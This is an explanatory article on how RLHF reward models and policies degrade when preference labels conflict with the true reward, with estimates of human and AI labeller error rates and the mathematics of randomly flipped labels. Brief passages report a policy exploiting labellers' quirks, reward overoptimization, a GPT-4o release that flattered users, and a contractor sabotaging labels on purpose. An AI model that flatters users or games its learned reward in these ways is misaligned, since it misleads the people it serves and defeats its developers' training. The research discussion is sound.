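# How reinforcement learning from human feedback degrades when some preference labels conflict with the true reward

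## What is a preference label, and when does it conflict with the true reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula. Annotators look at pairs of the system's outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a scoring function to these choices, then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks, teaching simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from comparisons of short video clips. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was much better at doing what users asked.

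A preference label records which response an annotator preferred. Annotators get some of these choices wrong, and the training procedure has no independent way to identify the errors.

### From a pair of answers to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check the latest sources. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct. The label consists of the question, the two answers and a mark showing which one the annotator preferred.

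Annotators often do more than pick one of two answers. According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a common interface offers a scale of five or eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce the response to a binary choice before fitting the reward model. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

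Training a language model with human feedback starts with demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write example answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the fine-tuned model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and these rankings supplied the preference labels.

Next comes the reward model, a function that gives any answer a single number. Developers typically build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

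P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a true reward of 2 and the Zuma answer has a true reward of 0. The formula then gives an 88% chance that an annotator picks Ramaphosa. Adding 5 to both rewards would leave this probability the same, because it depends only on the difference, so labels cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

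Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices that annotators made. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model already scores Ramaphosa 2 points above Zuma, a label preferring Ramaphosa contributes 0.13 to the loss and a label preferring Zuma contributes 2.13. Training on the second label therefore moves the two scores strongly towards each other and eventually reverses their order. The loss doesn't depend on whether the annotator was right.

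In the last step the developers train the language model itself, known as the policy, to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and r is now the learned reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start, and β sets the price of moving. Without this KL penalty the policy can drift towards strange outputs on which the reward model was never accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

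The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty, which amplifies differences in the learned reward whether or not they are correct. If a starting model gives the Zuma and Ramaphosa answers equal probability, and the learned reward is 2 points higher for Ramaphosa, the trained model answers "Ramaphosa" 88% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.5. If bad labels had reversed the sign of the learned difference, the model would answer "Zuma" at those same rates.

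Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges the reward-fitting and policy-training steps. It rearranges that solution to express the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's, plus a term that cancels when two answers share a prompt. Developers can then put this expression into the cross-entropy loss and train the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model.

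Simulated control uses the same setup, but annotators compare clips of behaviour one or two seconds long. A clip's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. Labelling continued while the agent learned, so later labels covered its newer behaviour.

### When a label conflicts, and why

A conflicting label ranks a pair in the opposite order to the true reward, which is the measure of quality that the developers want training to increase. In the example, a conflicting label ranks Zuma above Ramaphosa. Only the order matters, not the size of the difference, so an annotator who records "slightly better" for what deserved "much better" loses information but doesn't create a conflict.

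The Bradley-Terry model already produces some conflicting labels, since an annotator who follows it perfectly still picks Zuma 12% of the time. Experimenters usually add further errors. If they reverse each label with probability ε = 0.1, the share of labels for Zuma rises to about 19.5%. The 10% flip rate is therefore the share of labels the experimenter reversed, not the total share of conflicting labels in the data.

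The most familiar cause is a random slip, such as misreading the question, clicking the wrong option, or making a mistake at the end of a long shift. These slips are equally likely on every pair, easy or hard. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the assumed error rate never falls below 5%, even when one clip is vastly better. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted error rate approaches zero as the gap in reward widens.

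Other mistakes occur mostly on pairs that are hard to tell apart. If the Ramaphosa answer is paired with another that also names Ramaphosa and differs only in its wording, annotators will pick the worse one almost half the time. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe both random slips and errors on close pairs with a single function that gives the probability of a reversed label for each pair. The function is constant for random slips, but for errors on close pairs it rises as two clips become more alike or as the gap between their predicted rewards shrinks.

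The same function can depend on a feature that has little to do with quality, which makes the errors systematic. Li and colleagues simulate annotators whose chance of error varies with the force a robot applies at its joints, reasoning that violent movements look unstable. For text, Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting, flattery, and answers that open well. These preferences do not always produce a conflict. An annotator who simply likes longer answers would correctly choose Ramaphosa over Zuma, but would also choose a rambling wrong answer over a terse right one. Counting wrong labels therefore understates a systematic bias, because the reward model can also learn the preference for length from correct labels.

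Adversarial labels are ones that someone falsifies on purpose. For example, a person who wanted the model to name Zuma could mark the response that names him as better whenever a pair includes one. A single such label looks exactly like an accidental error. The difference is in which pairs the person chooses to falsify.

All four causes apply only when a right answer exists, and often there isn't one. Two careful people might agree that Ramaphosa is correct but disagree about the advice to check the latest sources, which one finds responsible and the other finds tiresome. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that research on text annotation has long held that disagreement can come from ambiguity, interpretation or differing values as well as from error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates logically inconsistent labels, which it classes as annotation errors,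 from legitimate differences of judgement.

When two careful people disagree, which of them has given a conflicting label depends on what the developers choose as the target. Liu and colleagues list the options: an average over everyone, the preferences of a subgroup, a separate reward for each user, or some robust compromise. If the target is an average, the minority's honest labels count as wrong by definition. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this by describing InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

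In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that every label records a preference. Drawing on decades of survey research, they argue that some annotators have no opinion and answer to be cooperative, some form an opinion on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, and some interpret the criterion differently from others, taking "helpful" to mean informative rather than emotionally supportive, for example. In their test, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, as in the presidential example. The problem is greatest for contested questions of value, where "conflict with the true reward" may have no definite meaning.

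### Building conflict on purpose

Measuring the effect of conflicting labels requires knowing which labels conflict, and nobody knows this when the annotators are human. The standard solution is to use a task whose true reward is known and have a program do the labelling. Christiano and colleagues ran such a program alongside their human annotators, and it always preferred the clip with the higher score. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered this unrealistically perfect. Their benchmark, *B-Pref*, covers simulated walking and robotic manipulation and provides scripted teachers that each differ from the perfect one in a single way.

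| Teacher | Rule | Can it produce conflicting labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total true reward | No |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities | Yes, mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | Starts from the oracle's choice and reverses it with probability ε = 0.1 | Yes, at the same rate on every pair |
| Myopic | Compares totals in which each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next | Yes, when a clip's beginning and end differ in quality |
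| Skip | Discards the pair if both clips fall below a reward threshold | No |
| Equal | Records a tie if the two totals lie within a threshold | No |

Under the myopic rule, a step ten places before the end of a clip carries about a third of the weight of the last one, so a robot that stumbles early and recovers can beat one that walks well and wobbles at the end. When choosing between two clips would carry little information, the skip teacher withholds the label and the equal teacher marks the clips as equally good, so neither gives wrong labels. Lee and colleagues found that agents often did poorly when the teacher could give wrong labels.

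Text has no built-in score, so researchers create one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did the same with an 11-billion-parameter gold model and then corrupted its labels in three ways: reversing them at random, drawing them with Bradley-Terry probabilities at an adjustable temperature, or adding random noise to the gold scores before comparing them. They left out several of B-Pref's teachers as unsuited to text. A myopic teacher, for example, would grade the Ramaphosa answer on little more than its advice to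 check the news, but readers do not usually judge an answer by its last few words.

In such experiments, a researcher can set the exact share of reversed labels, hold everything else fixed, repeat the run with new random seeds and measure the true reward at the end. To find out how much of a decline the reversed labels caused, the researcher must compare the run with clean-label training, because the true reward can fall even when no labels conflict with it. In the 2022 study, every label agreed with the gold model, but the gold score still rose at first and then fell as the policy trained harder against the learned reward.

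The simulation mostly leaves out the human side of labeling. A gold model is itself trained on human labels and inherits their mistakes, which the simulation then treats as truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name this as the main limitation of their design. It captures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not between the labels and what people wanted. They also warn that one reward model may resemble another more than it resembles a person, which could make the gold model too easy to imitate. The simulation also omits honest disagreement between annotators, because a gold model gives each response a single score. And it introduces one kind of error at a time, whereas a tired annotator who prefers long answers makes several kinds at once. A degradation curve from simulated labels is therefore good evidence about that kind of error at that rate, but weaker evidence about real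 annotators.

### Three yardsticks

Reward-model accuracy, one of the three main ways researchers report the damage from conflicting labels, is the share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Measuring it takes little compute because it requires no policy training, but "correctly" can mean in agreement with the true reward or with the held-out labels. If 20% of those labels are flipped at random, a reward model that ranks every pair by the true reward scores only about 80% against them.

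For language models, the usual measure of the finished policy is its win rate, the share of prompts on which its answer beats a comparison model's. Either people or a gold model can judge the answers. For example, human labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. In control tasks, researchers use the true return, the total true reward an agent collects. Lee and colleagues divide it by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that training on the labels worked as well as training on the true reward.

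A reward model can be accurate and still train a policy poorly. Accuracy measures only whether the scores are in the right order. A reward model that scores Ramaphosa slightly above Zuma is as accurate as one that scores him far above, but it gives the policy much less to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly if it barely separates the answers the policy is likely to give, while a far less accurate one can raise it faster. The paper's experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this. Accuracy also depends on the test pairs, and a benchmark's pairs may look nothing like what the policy writes late in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that higher accuracy tends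 to go with better policies, but that policy quality varies considerably among reward models of similar accuracy.

Win rates have a different weakness, because they depend on the judge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to let the same pool of labellers train a model and then grade it, because a policy that has learned to exploit their quirks will score well. Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI shipped a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. According to Lambert's lecture slides, offline benchmarks looked good and users in side-by-side tests preferred the new model, but expert testers had said it "felt off".

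Win rate and normalised return also use different scales, so a ten-point fall in win rate is not equivalent to a 0.1 fall in normalised return. A win rate of 50% against the starting model means training produced no improvement, whereas a normalised return of 0.5 means the agent got half the return it could have earned with the true reward. Win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win, so a policy that is slightly better on every prompt scores 100%.

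## How many real preference labels are wrong?

Researchers have no known true reward to check human labels against, so they measure how often two people choose the same answer. The published figures are compatible with error rates from about one label in ten to more than one in three, depending on the annotators, the task and the method used to convert disagreement into an error rate.

### What the agreement figures compare

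*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports the lowest of the well-known agreement rates. Anthropic collected crowd workers' choices for the paper and later released them as the public dataset HH-RLHF. Its researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic had selected the workers by spot-checking their writing, not their labels. The comparison covered about 320 pairs, so the margin of error is roughly five points either way. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, since their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

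OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other more often. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the people who labelled InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3% among a separate group who labelled none of it. The second group had not taken the screening test that the training labellers passed, so screening does not explain the higher figure. They also cite 73% agreement between researchers on an earlier summarisation project, so disagreement on about a quarter of pairs is not limited to careless or poorly paid workers.

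Gao and colleagues' study of preference noise lists a third figure, 19–37%, as the noise rate of crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. The numbers come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), whose 58 labellers were mostly graduate students, not crowd workers. When two labellers both named a winner, they picked the same answer on 81% of pairs. When ties counted as a third verdict, they agreed on 63%. Subtracting these figures from 100 gives 19 and 37, so the range measures how often labellers disagreed, not how often their labels were wrong, and its upper end includes cases where one person saw a tie and the other saw a winner.

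The way ties are counted can greatly affect how often annotators appear to agree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas, two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time but named opposite winners only 10% of the time. Bai and colleagues left ties and the weakest preferences out of their training data, so the MT-Bench figure without ties is more relevant to labels collected that way.

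### From disagreement to error

Even 19% is not an error rate. When two people choose different answers and one answer really is better, only one of them is wrong. Here ε is the chance that an annotator's label conflicts with the true reward, from whatever cause. If two annotators err independently at this rate, they disagree whenever exactly one of them errs:

P(disagree) = 2ε(1 − ε)

Solving for ε, with a as the agreement rate, gives:

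ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% therefore implies an error rate of about 16%. Out of 100 pairs, both annotators would be right on about 70, both would be wrong on 3, and they would disagree on 27. Agreement of 63% implies an error rate of about 25%.

The Anthropic comparison needs an adjustment because the researchers may well have been more accurate than the crowd workers. The workers' error rate is about 31% if the researchers erred on 16% of pairs, as the summarisation figure would suggest, and 37% if the researchers never erred.

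The formula also assumes that every pair is equally difficult. Suppose instead that annotators always judge half the pairs correctly and guess on the rest. Two annotators will then disagree on 25% of all pairs, and each will be wrong on 25%, but the formula would give an error rate of 15%. When difficulty varies, the true average error rate is always higher than the formula's answer, but it can't exceed the disagreement rate unless there are pairs that most annotators get wrong. Difficulty varies in real data too. On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality.

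| Comparison | Agreement | Error rate if all pairs are equally hard | Ceiling if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and crowd workers | 63% | 25% | 37% |
| InstructGPT training labellers | 73% | 16% | 27% |
| InstructGPT held-out labellers | 77% | 13% | 23% |
| MT-Bench labellers, without ties | 81% | 11% | 19% |

Treating disagreement as noise, as Gao and colleagues do, amounts to taking the last column.

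### Where the calculation breaks down

Both columns assume that annotators make mistakes independently. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowd workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Two workers who both neglect to click the link will agree on the wrong label. If annotators always pick the longer answer, they agree on every pair, and the formula gives an error rate of zero. The equation also has two solutions. Agreement of 73% fits an error rate of 84% just as well as 16%, so agreement alone cannot distinguish annotators who are mostly right from annotators who are mostly wrong in the same way.

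Questions with no right answer have the opposite effect and make the estimated error rate too high. Suppose 70% of people like a thorough answer and 30% like a brief one. Two people picked at random will disagree 42% of the time, and the formula will give each of them a 30% error rate although neither has made a mistake. The wording of the task can create some of this disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers who gave a single overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. Agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when the researchers asked about the two separately. At least some of the disagreement over the single question probably arose because people weighed helpfulness against safety differently.

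Asking the same person twice removes differences of taste between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, choosing the answer they would rather receive. They picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If their errors on the two occasions were independent, this implies an error rate of 20% relative to each person's own preference. The sample is small, and some changes may have been to "about the same" rather than reversals. "Slightly better" judgements were so unstable that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

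Ghafouri and colleagues found larger swings in ratings. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded versions of the same request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. Preference labels are probably less inconsistent than these scores, because a person whose sense of the scale drifts between sessions can still choose consistently between two answers shown side by side.

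Ghafouri and colleagues found that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts changed without the inconsistent raters. Their data came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts. To measure a person's inconsistency, they compared the spread of that person's ratings within a topic, such as self-harm, with the spread in random sets of the same person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm on average, so dropping the other half moved verdicts towards "harmful", and adding more voters does not cancel out inconsistency of this kind.

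The 18.6% figure warrants caution, partly because it may combine two comparisons. The paper's appendix reports that 17 of 150 verdicts (11%) change when only the consistent half votes and 11 change when only the inconsistent half votes, which together come to 18.7%. PluriHarms also concentrates on borderline prompts, where a small shift in ratings is enough to change the verdict. In addition, the measure can count careful judgement as inconsistency. A rater who distinguishes a question about preventing self-harm from a request for methods will give widely spread ratings within that topic, while one who marks everything about self-harm as dangerous will look consistent. The result shows that the choice of raters matters on contested prompts, but not that the excluded raters were wrong.

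### The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find wrong labels without more human labeling. They used Cleanlab, an open-source program that looks for examples where a classifier confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF, or 39%.

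This estimate is probably too high, because the method seems to have changed what the labels mean. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, almost exactly half the number of samples. Pan and colleagues use models that score one response at a time, so they appear to have split each pair into two samples, labeling the preferred response "good" and the rejected one "bad". If an annotator compares two correct answers and rightly prefers the clearer one, the other correct answer is labeled "bad". A good classifier would flag that sample, even though the annotator made no error.

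The results for other datasets fit this explanation. The program flagged 48% of SHP, which also records relative choices and comes from Reddit votes, but only 1.4% to 6.1% of three datasets that contain graded scores. A classifier that had learned nothing would flag roughly 50%.

Earlier results with AI labellers also cast doubt on the 39% estimate. According to figures Gao and colleagues collected, AI labellers agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF about 70–72% of the time. If 39% of those labels were wrong at random, even a perfect labeller would agree with only 61% of them. The estimate could still be right if the AI labellers shared many of the annotators' mistakes, but the flagging method does not show that they did.

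### Annotators who do not try

Some wrong labels are deliberate. In the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) quotes a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and wanted to sabotage their training. The contractor said they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst output.

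The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material. That is reasonable if only the number of annotators matters. If one annotator in 200 always chose the worse answer and the rest erred on 16% of pairs, the overall error rate would rise by less than half a percentage point. A single anonymous account can't establish how common such behaviour is.

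More of the contractors in the article took a different shortcut, which was to have AI do the work. OpenAI forbids this for people who rate its models' responses, but Cox found that several had lost their jobs for doing it, and one contractor said it happened "all the time". Reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, so they look for signs such as repetitive wording or suspiciously fast work. A choice between two responses has no wording to inspect. Some unknown share of supposedly human labels therefore has the error rate of an AI system.

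### How often AI labellers are wrong

Many developers now use AI labellers openly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs that already had reference labels. The three averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that includes factual accuracy, mathematics and following precise instructions, and 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements. Five open-weight models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters scored about 65% on both datasets.

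The three frontier models also made many of the same mistakes. On RewardBench, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When errors overlap this much, the agreement formula gives an error rate that is far too low. Two such judges who are each wrong 8% of the time will agree on about 94% of pairs, and the formula would then give an error rate of 3%. Voting does not solve the problem either. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the majority verdict of the three models was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average single model.

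Errors in the reference labels may cause some of this overlap. If a reference label is wrong, every judge who gets that pair right appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing up to 10% of the reference labels for their ten open-weight judges, and the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But for judges who rarely err, a few wrong reference labels would account for a larger share of the apparent errors. Similarly, the 29% error rate on PKU-SafeRLHF includes both the models' mistakes and those of the people and AI systems that labelled the dataset.

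Comparisons with human experts have the same difficulty. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority preference of three experts 75.3% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers matched one another. The remaining 25% is not a reliable measure of the model's error rate, because the human majority can also be wrong. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed chatbot responses, and OpenAI's o3 came closer to their average score than individual workers did. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they examined cases where it disagreed with the crowd.

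## What do randomly flipped labels do to the learned reward and the policy?

Random flips, which reverse each label with the same probability ε, are the only kind of label error whose effects we can work out almost entirely on paper. Many experiments with noisy preference labels use random flips, and these calculations provide a baseline for interpreting the results.

### The flip formula

Suppose that, before any flips, a share p of the labels on some pair favours answer A over answer B. After the flips, a label favours A either because it did so originally and survived, or because it favoured B and got reversed:

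p' = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

In the presidential example, 88% of labels favour the Ramaphosa answer. With a flip rate of 25%, only 69% do. Subtracting one half from both sides makes the pattern clearer:

p' − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies every preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε. When ε is below 50%, this factor is positive and most labels on each pair still favour the better answer. At 50%, the labels carry no information about which answer is better. Above 50%, the factor is negative, most labels favour the worse answer, and a reward model fitted to them learns the reverse ranking. A dataset with 90% of its labels flipped is as informative as one with 10% flipped, but only to someone who knows to reverse the labels.

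Experimenters usually add flips to labels that already contain errors. If those errors are also random flips, the two factors, each equal to 1 − 2 × the flip rate, multiply. Suppose annotators have already reversed 16% of labels, the rate implied by the agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, and an experimenter then flips a random 25% of all the labels. The combined factor is 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34, so the total flip rate is 33%, not 41%, because some of the new flips undo old ones. If the original and added flip rates are both below 50%, the total is also below 50%.

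Some lopsided errors also reduce to random flips. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers annotators whose error rate depends on whether the better answer comes first or second. An annotator might always be right when the better answer comes first, but wrong half the time when it comes second. If the developers shuffle the order of the answers, every pair has a 25% chance of being flipped. Nishimori and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's. That case is harder to accept, because shuffling doesn't remove the bias. GPT-4's style is visible in the answer itself, so a reward model can learn to reward it.

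### Why the learned gap shrinks

During training, each label pushes the two scores apart or together with a strength equal to the probability the reward model currently gives the opposite choice. If the model already scores Ramaphosa 2 points above Zuma, a label for Ramaphosa pushes the scores apart with strength 0.12, and a label for Zuma pushes them together with strength 0.88. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise DPO for this weighting in *ROPO*, because it gives the most influence to the labels most likely to be wrong.

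On clean labels the two pushes balance, because the weak push comes from 88% of the labels and the strong one from 12%. With 25% of labels flipped, 31% now favour Zuma, and at a gap of 2 their combined push is more than three times as strong as the push from the other side. The gap closes until the model's predicted preference equals the observed one. Writing Δ for the true gap and Δ' for the learned gap, that happens at:

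Δ' = ln(p' / (1 − p')) = ln( ((1 − ε)e^Δ + ε) / (εe^Δ + 1 − ε) )

This is the result with unlimited labels on a single pair, so the shrinkage does not come from having too little data.

| Flip rate | Learned gap when the true gap is 2 | Learned gap when the true gap is 4 | Ceiling on any learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 4.00 | none |
| 10% | 1.42 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
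| 40% | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 45% | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The ceiling exists because even a very bad answer is marked as preferred in a share ε of the labels. The observed preference rate for the better answer therefore never exceeds 1 − ε, and the learned gap never exceeds ln((1 − ε)/ε). Larger gaps shrink by a larger fraction. At a flip rate of 25%, a tiny gap shrinks by half, a gap of 2 by 60%, and a gap of 4 by 74%. As a result, the reward model can still tell good answers from bad ones but can barely separate bad answers from terrible ones.

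Christiano and colleagues avoided this ceiling in their control experiments by including an assumed rate of random answers in the formula that turns rewards into predicted choices. That rate is equivalent to flipping 5% of labels, which would otherwise cap the reward gap between two clips at 2.94. Because the formula already allowed for random errors, the learned rewards could stay far apart despite an occasional absurd label.

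Reward models trained on real data show the same loss of contrast. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. As the flip rate rose, the models' predicted preferences moved towards 50% but did not reverse, so accuracy held up well at moderate flip rates. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels cut the calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident, and the flips reduced that overconfidence but did not improve ranking.

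### Why no single reward fits

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so the gap between the best and worst of three answers must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. The gaps learned from randomly flipped labels are shrunken and don't add up this way. If we add a third answer to the example, one that names Zuma and cites an invented election as evidence, with a true reward of −2, the true gaps are 2 between Ramaphosa and plain Zuma, 2 between plain Zuma and the invented election, and 4 between Ramaphosa and the invented election. At a flip rate of 25%, the gaps that fit the labels on these pairs are 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05. Since 0.80 + 0.80 is 1.60, no set of three scores can produce all three gaps.

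Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley-Terry model can't match the data, training finds the closest fit, measured by KL divergence between the observed and predicted preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. If the three pairs in the example appear equally often, the best fit has two gaps of 0.63, which makes the overall gap 1.26. This puts neighbouring answers too close together and the extremes too far apart. If annotators compare only neighbours, the model fits each neighbouring gap at 0.80 and infers an overall gap of 1.60. The learned reward therefore depends on which pairs the developers chose to compare, whereas with enough clean Bradley-Terry labels it would not.

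The choice of pairs also affects whether the compromise keeps the answers in the right order. The order is kept in the most favourable case, where annotators compare all pairs equally often, labels are unlimited and the reward function is unrestricted. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted reward then ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer, known in voting theory as the Borda count. Random flips pull every such average towards one half by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same for any flip rate below 50%.

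Real datasets contain only a small fraction of the possible pairs, so random flips can reverse the learned order of two answers even with unlimited labels on those pairs. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have true rewards of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. At a flip rate of 10%, the reward model learns that A is 2.05 above D. It learns a gap of 1.12 for each of the other two pairs, which puts B 2.24 above D and therefore above A. Clean labels on the same three pairs would have recovered the true order.

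How often this happens is unclear. It requires two answers that annotators seldom compare directly and that are linked to the rest of the data by steps of very different sizes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that sparse comparisons and limited reward functions obscure the Borda result in practice. A neural reward model also generalizes across thousands of prompts, which could correct such errors or spread them.

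### How many more labels flips cost

With limited data, shrinkage has a second effect: the signal becomes harder to tell from chance. Suppose 60% of clean labels favour the better of two answers. About 100 labels are enough to put that majority two standard errors away from an even split. With 25% of labels flipped, the majority falls to 55%. The signal has halved while the random variation in the labels has barely changed, and because that variation falls only with the square root of the number of labels, it takes 400 labels to reach the same confidence. In general the number of labels needed grows by a factor of:

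1 / (1 − 2ε)²

| Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to clean data | Clean labels that 100,000 flipped ones are worth | Equivalent number of times the dataset is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 64,000 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 4 times | 25,000 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 25 times | 4,000 | 4.6 |
| 45% | 100 times | 1,000 | 6.6 |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives this factor for training a language model on preferences. The proof assumes a DPO loss corrected for a known flip rate and a simplified policy in which only the last layer is trained. It doesn't show that ordinary DPO does as well.

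No method can avoid the rise in error as the flip rate ε approaches 50%. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, studied flips as a way to protect annotators' privacy. Annotators reverse their own answers with a known probability, so nobody can be sure what any of them really chose. For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, the paper proves a lower limit on the error of any method that gives annotators this protection. Converted into flip rates, the limit grows at the same rate, 1/(1 − 2ε)², as ε approaches 50%.

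The last column of the table shows why performance should fall slowly at first and steeply later. Reward models usually gain a little accuracy each time the dataset doubles. Shen and colleagues found gains of 2.4–4.7% per doubling on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that benefited most from extra labels. If halving the dataset loses about as much accuracy as doubling it gains, then raising the flip rate from 0 to 25% does as much damage as two halvings, and so does raising it from 40% to 45%. A large dataset can absorb the early losses, but any dataset becomes too small as the flip rate approaches 50%.

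This prediction assumes that training averages over the labels and does not memorise them. Nishimori and colleagues' experiment with pictures of handwritten digits shows what can happen when that assumption fails. They labelled 10,000 pairs with Bradley-Terry probabilities, counting the larger digit as better, then flipped some labels and trained a small neural network for 100 passes. With the standard loss, the network picked the larger digit in 89.8% of test pairs after training on unflipped labels, and in 80.8%, 73.9%, 66.2% and 58.3% at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Accuracy fell almost linearly, with no slower decline at low flip rates.

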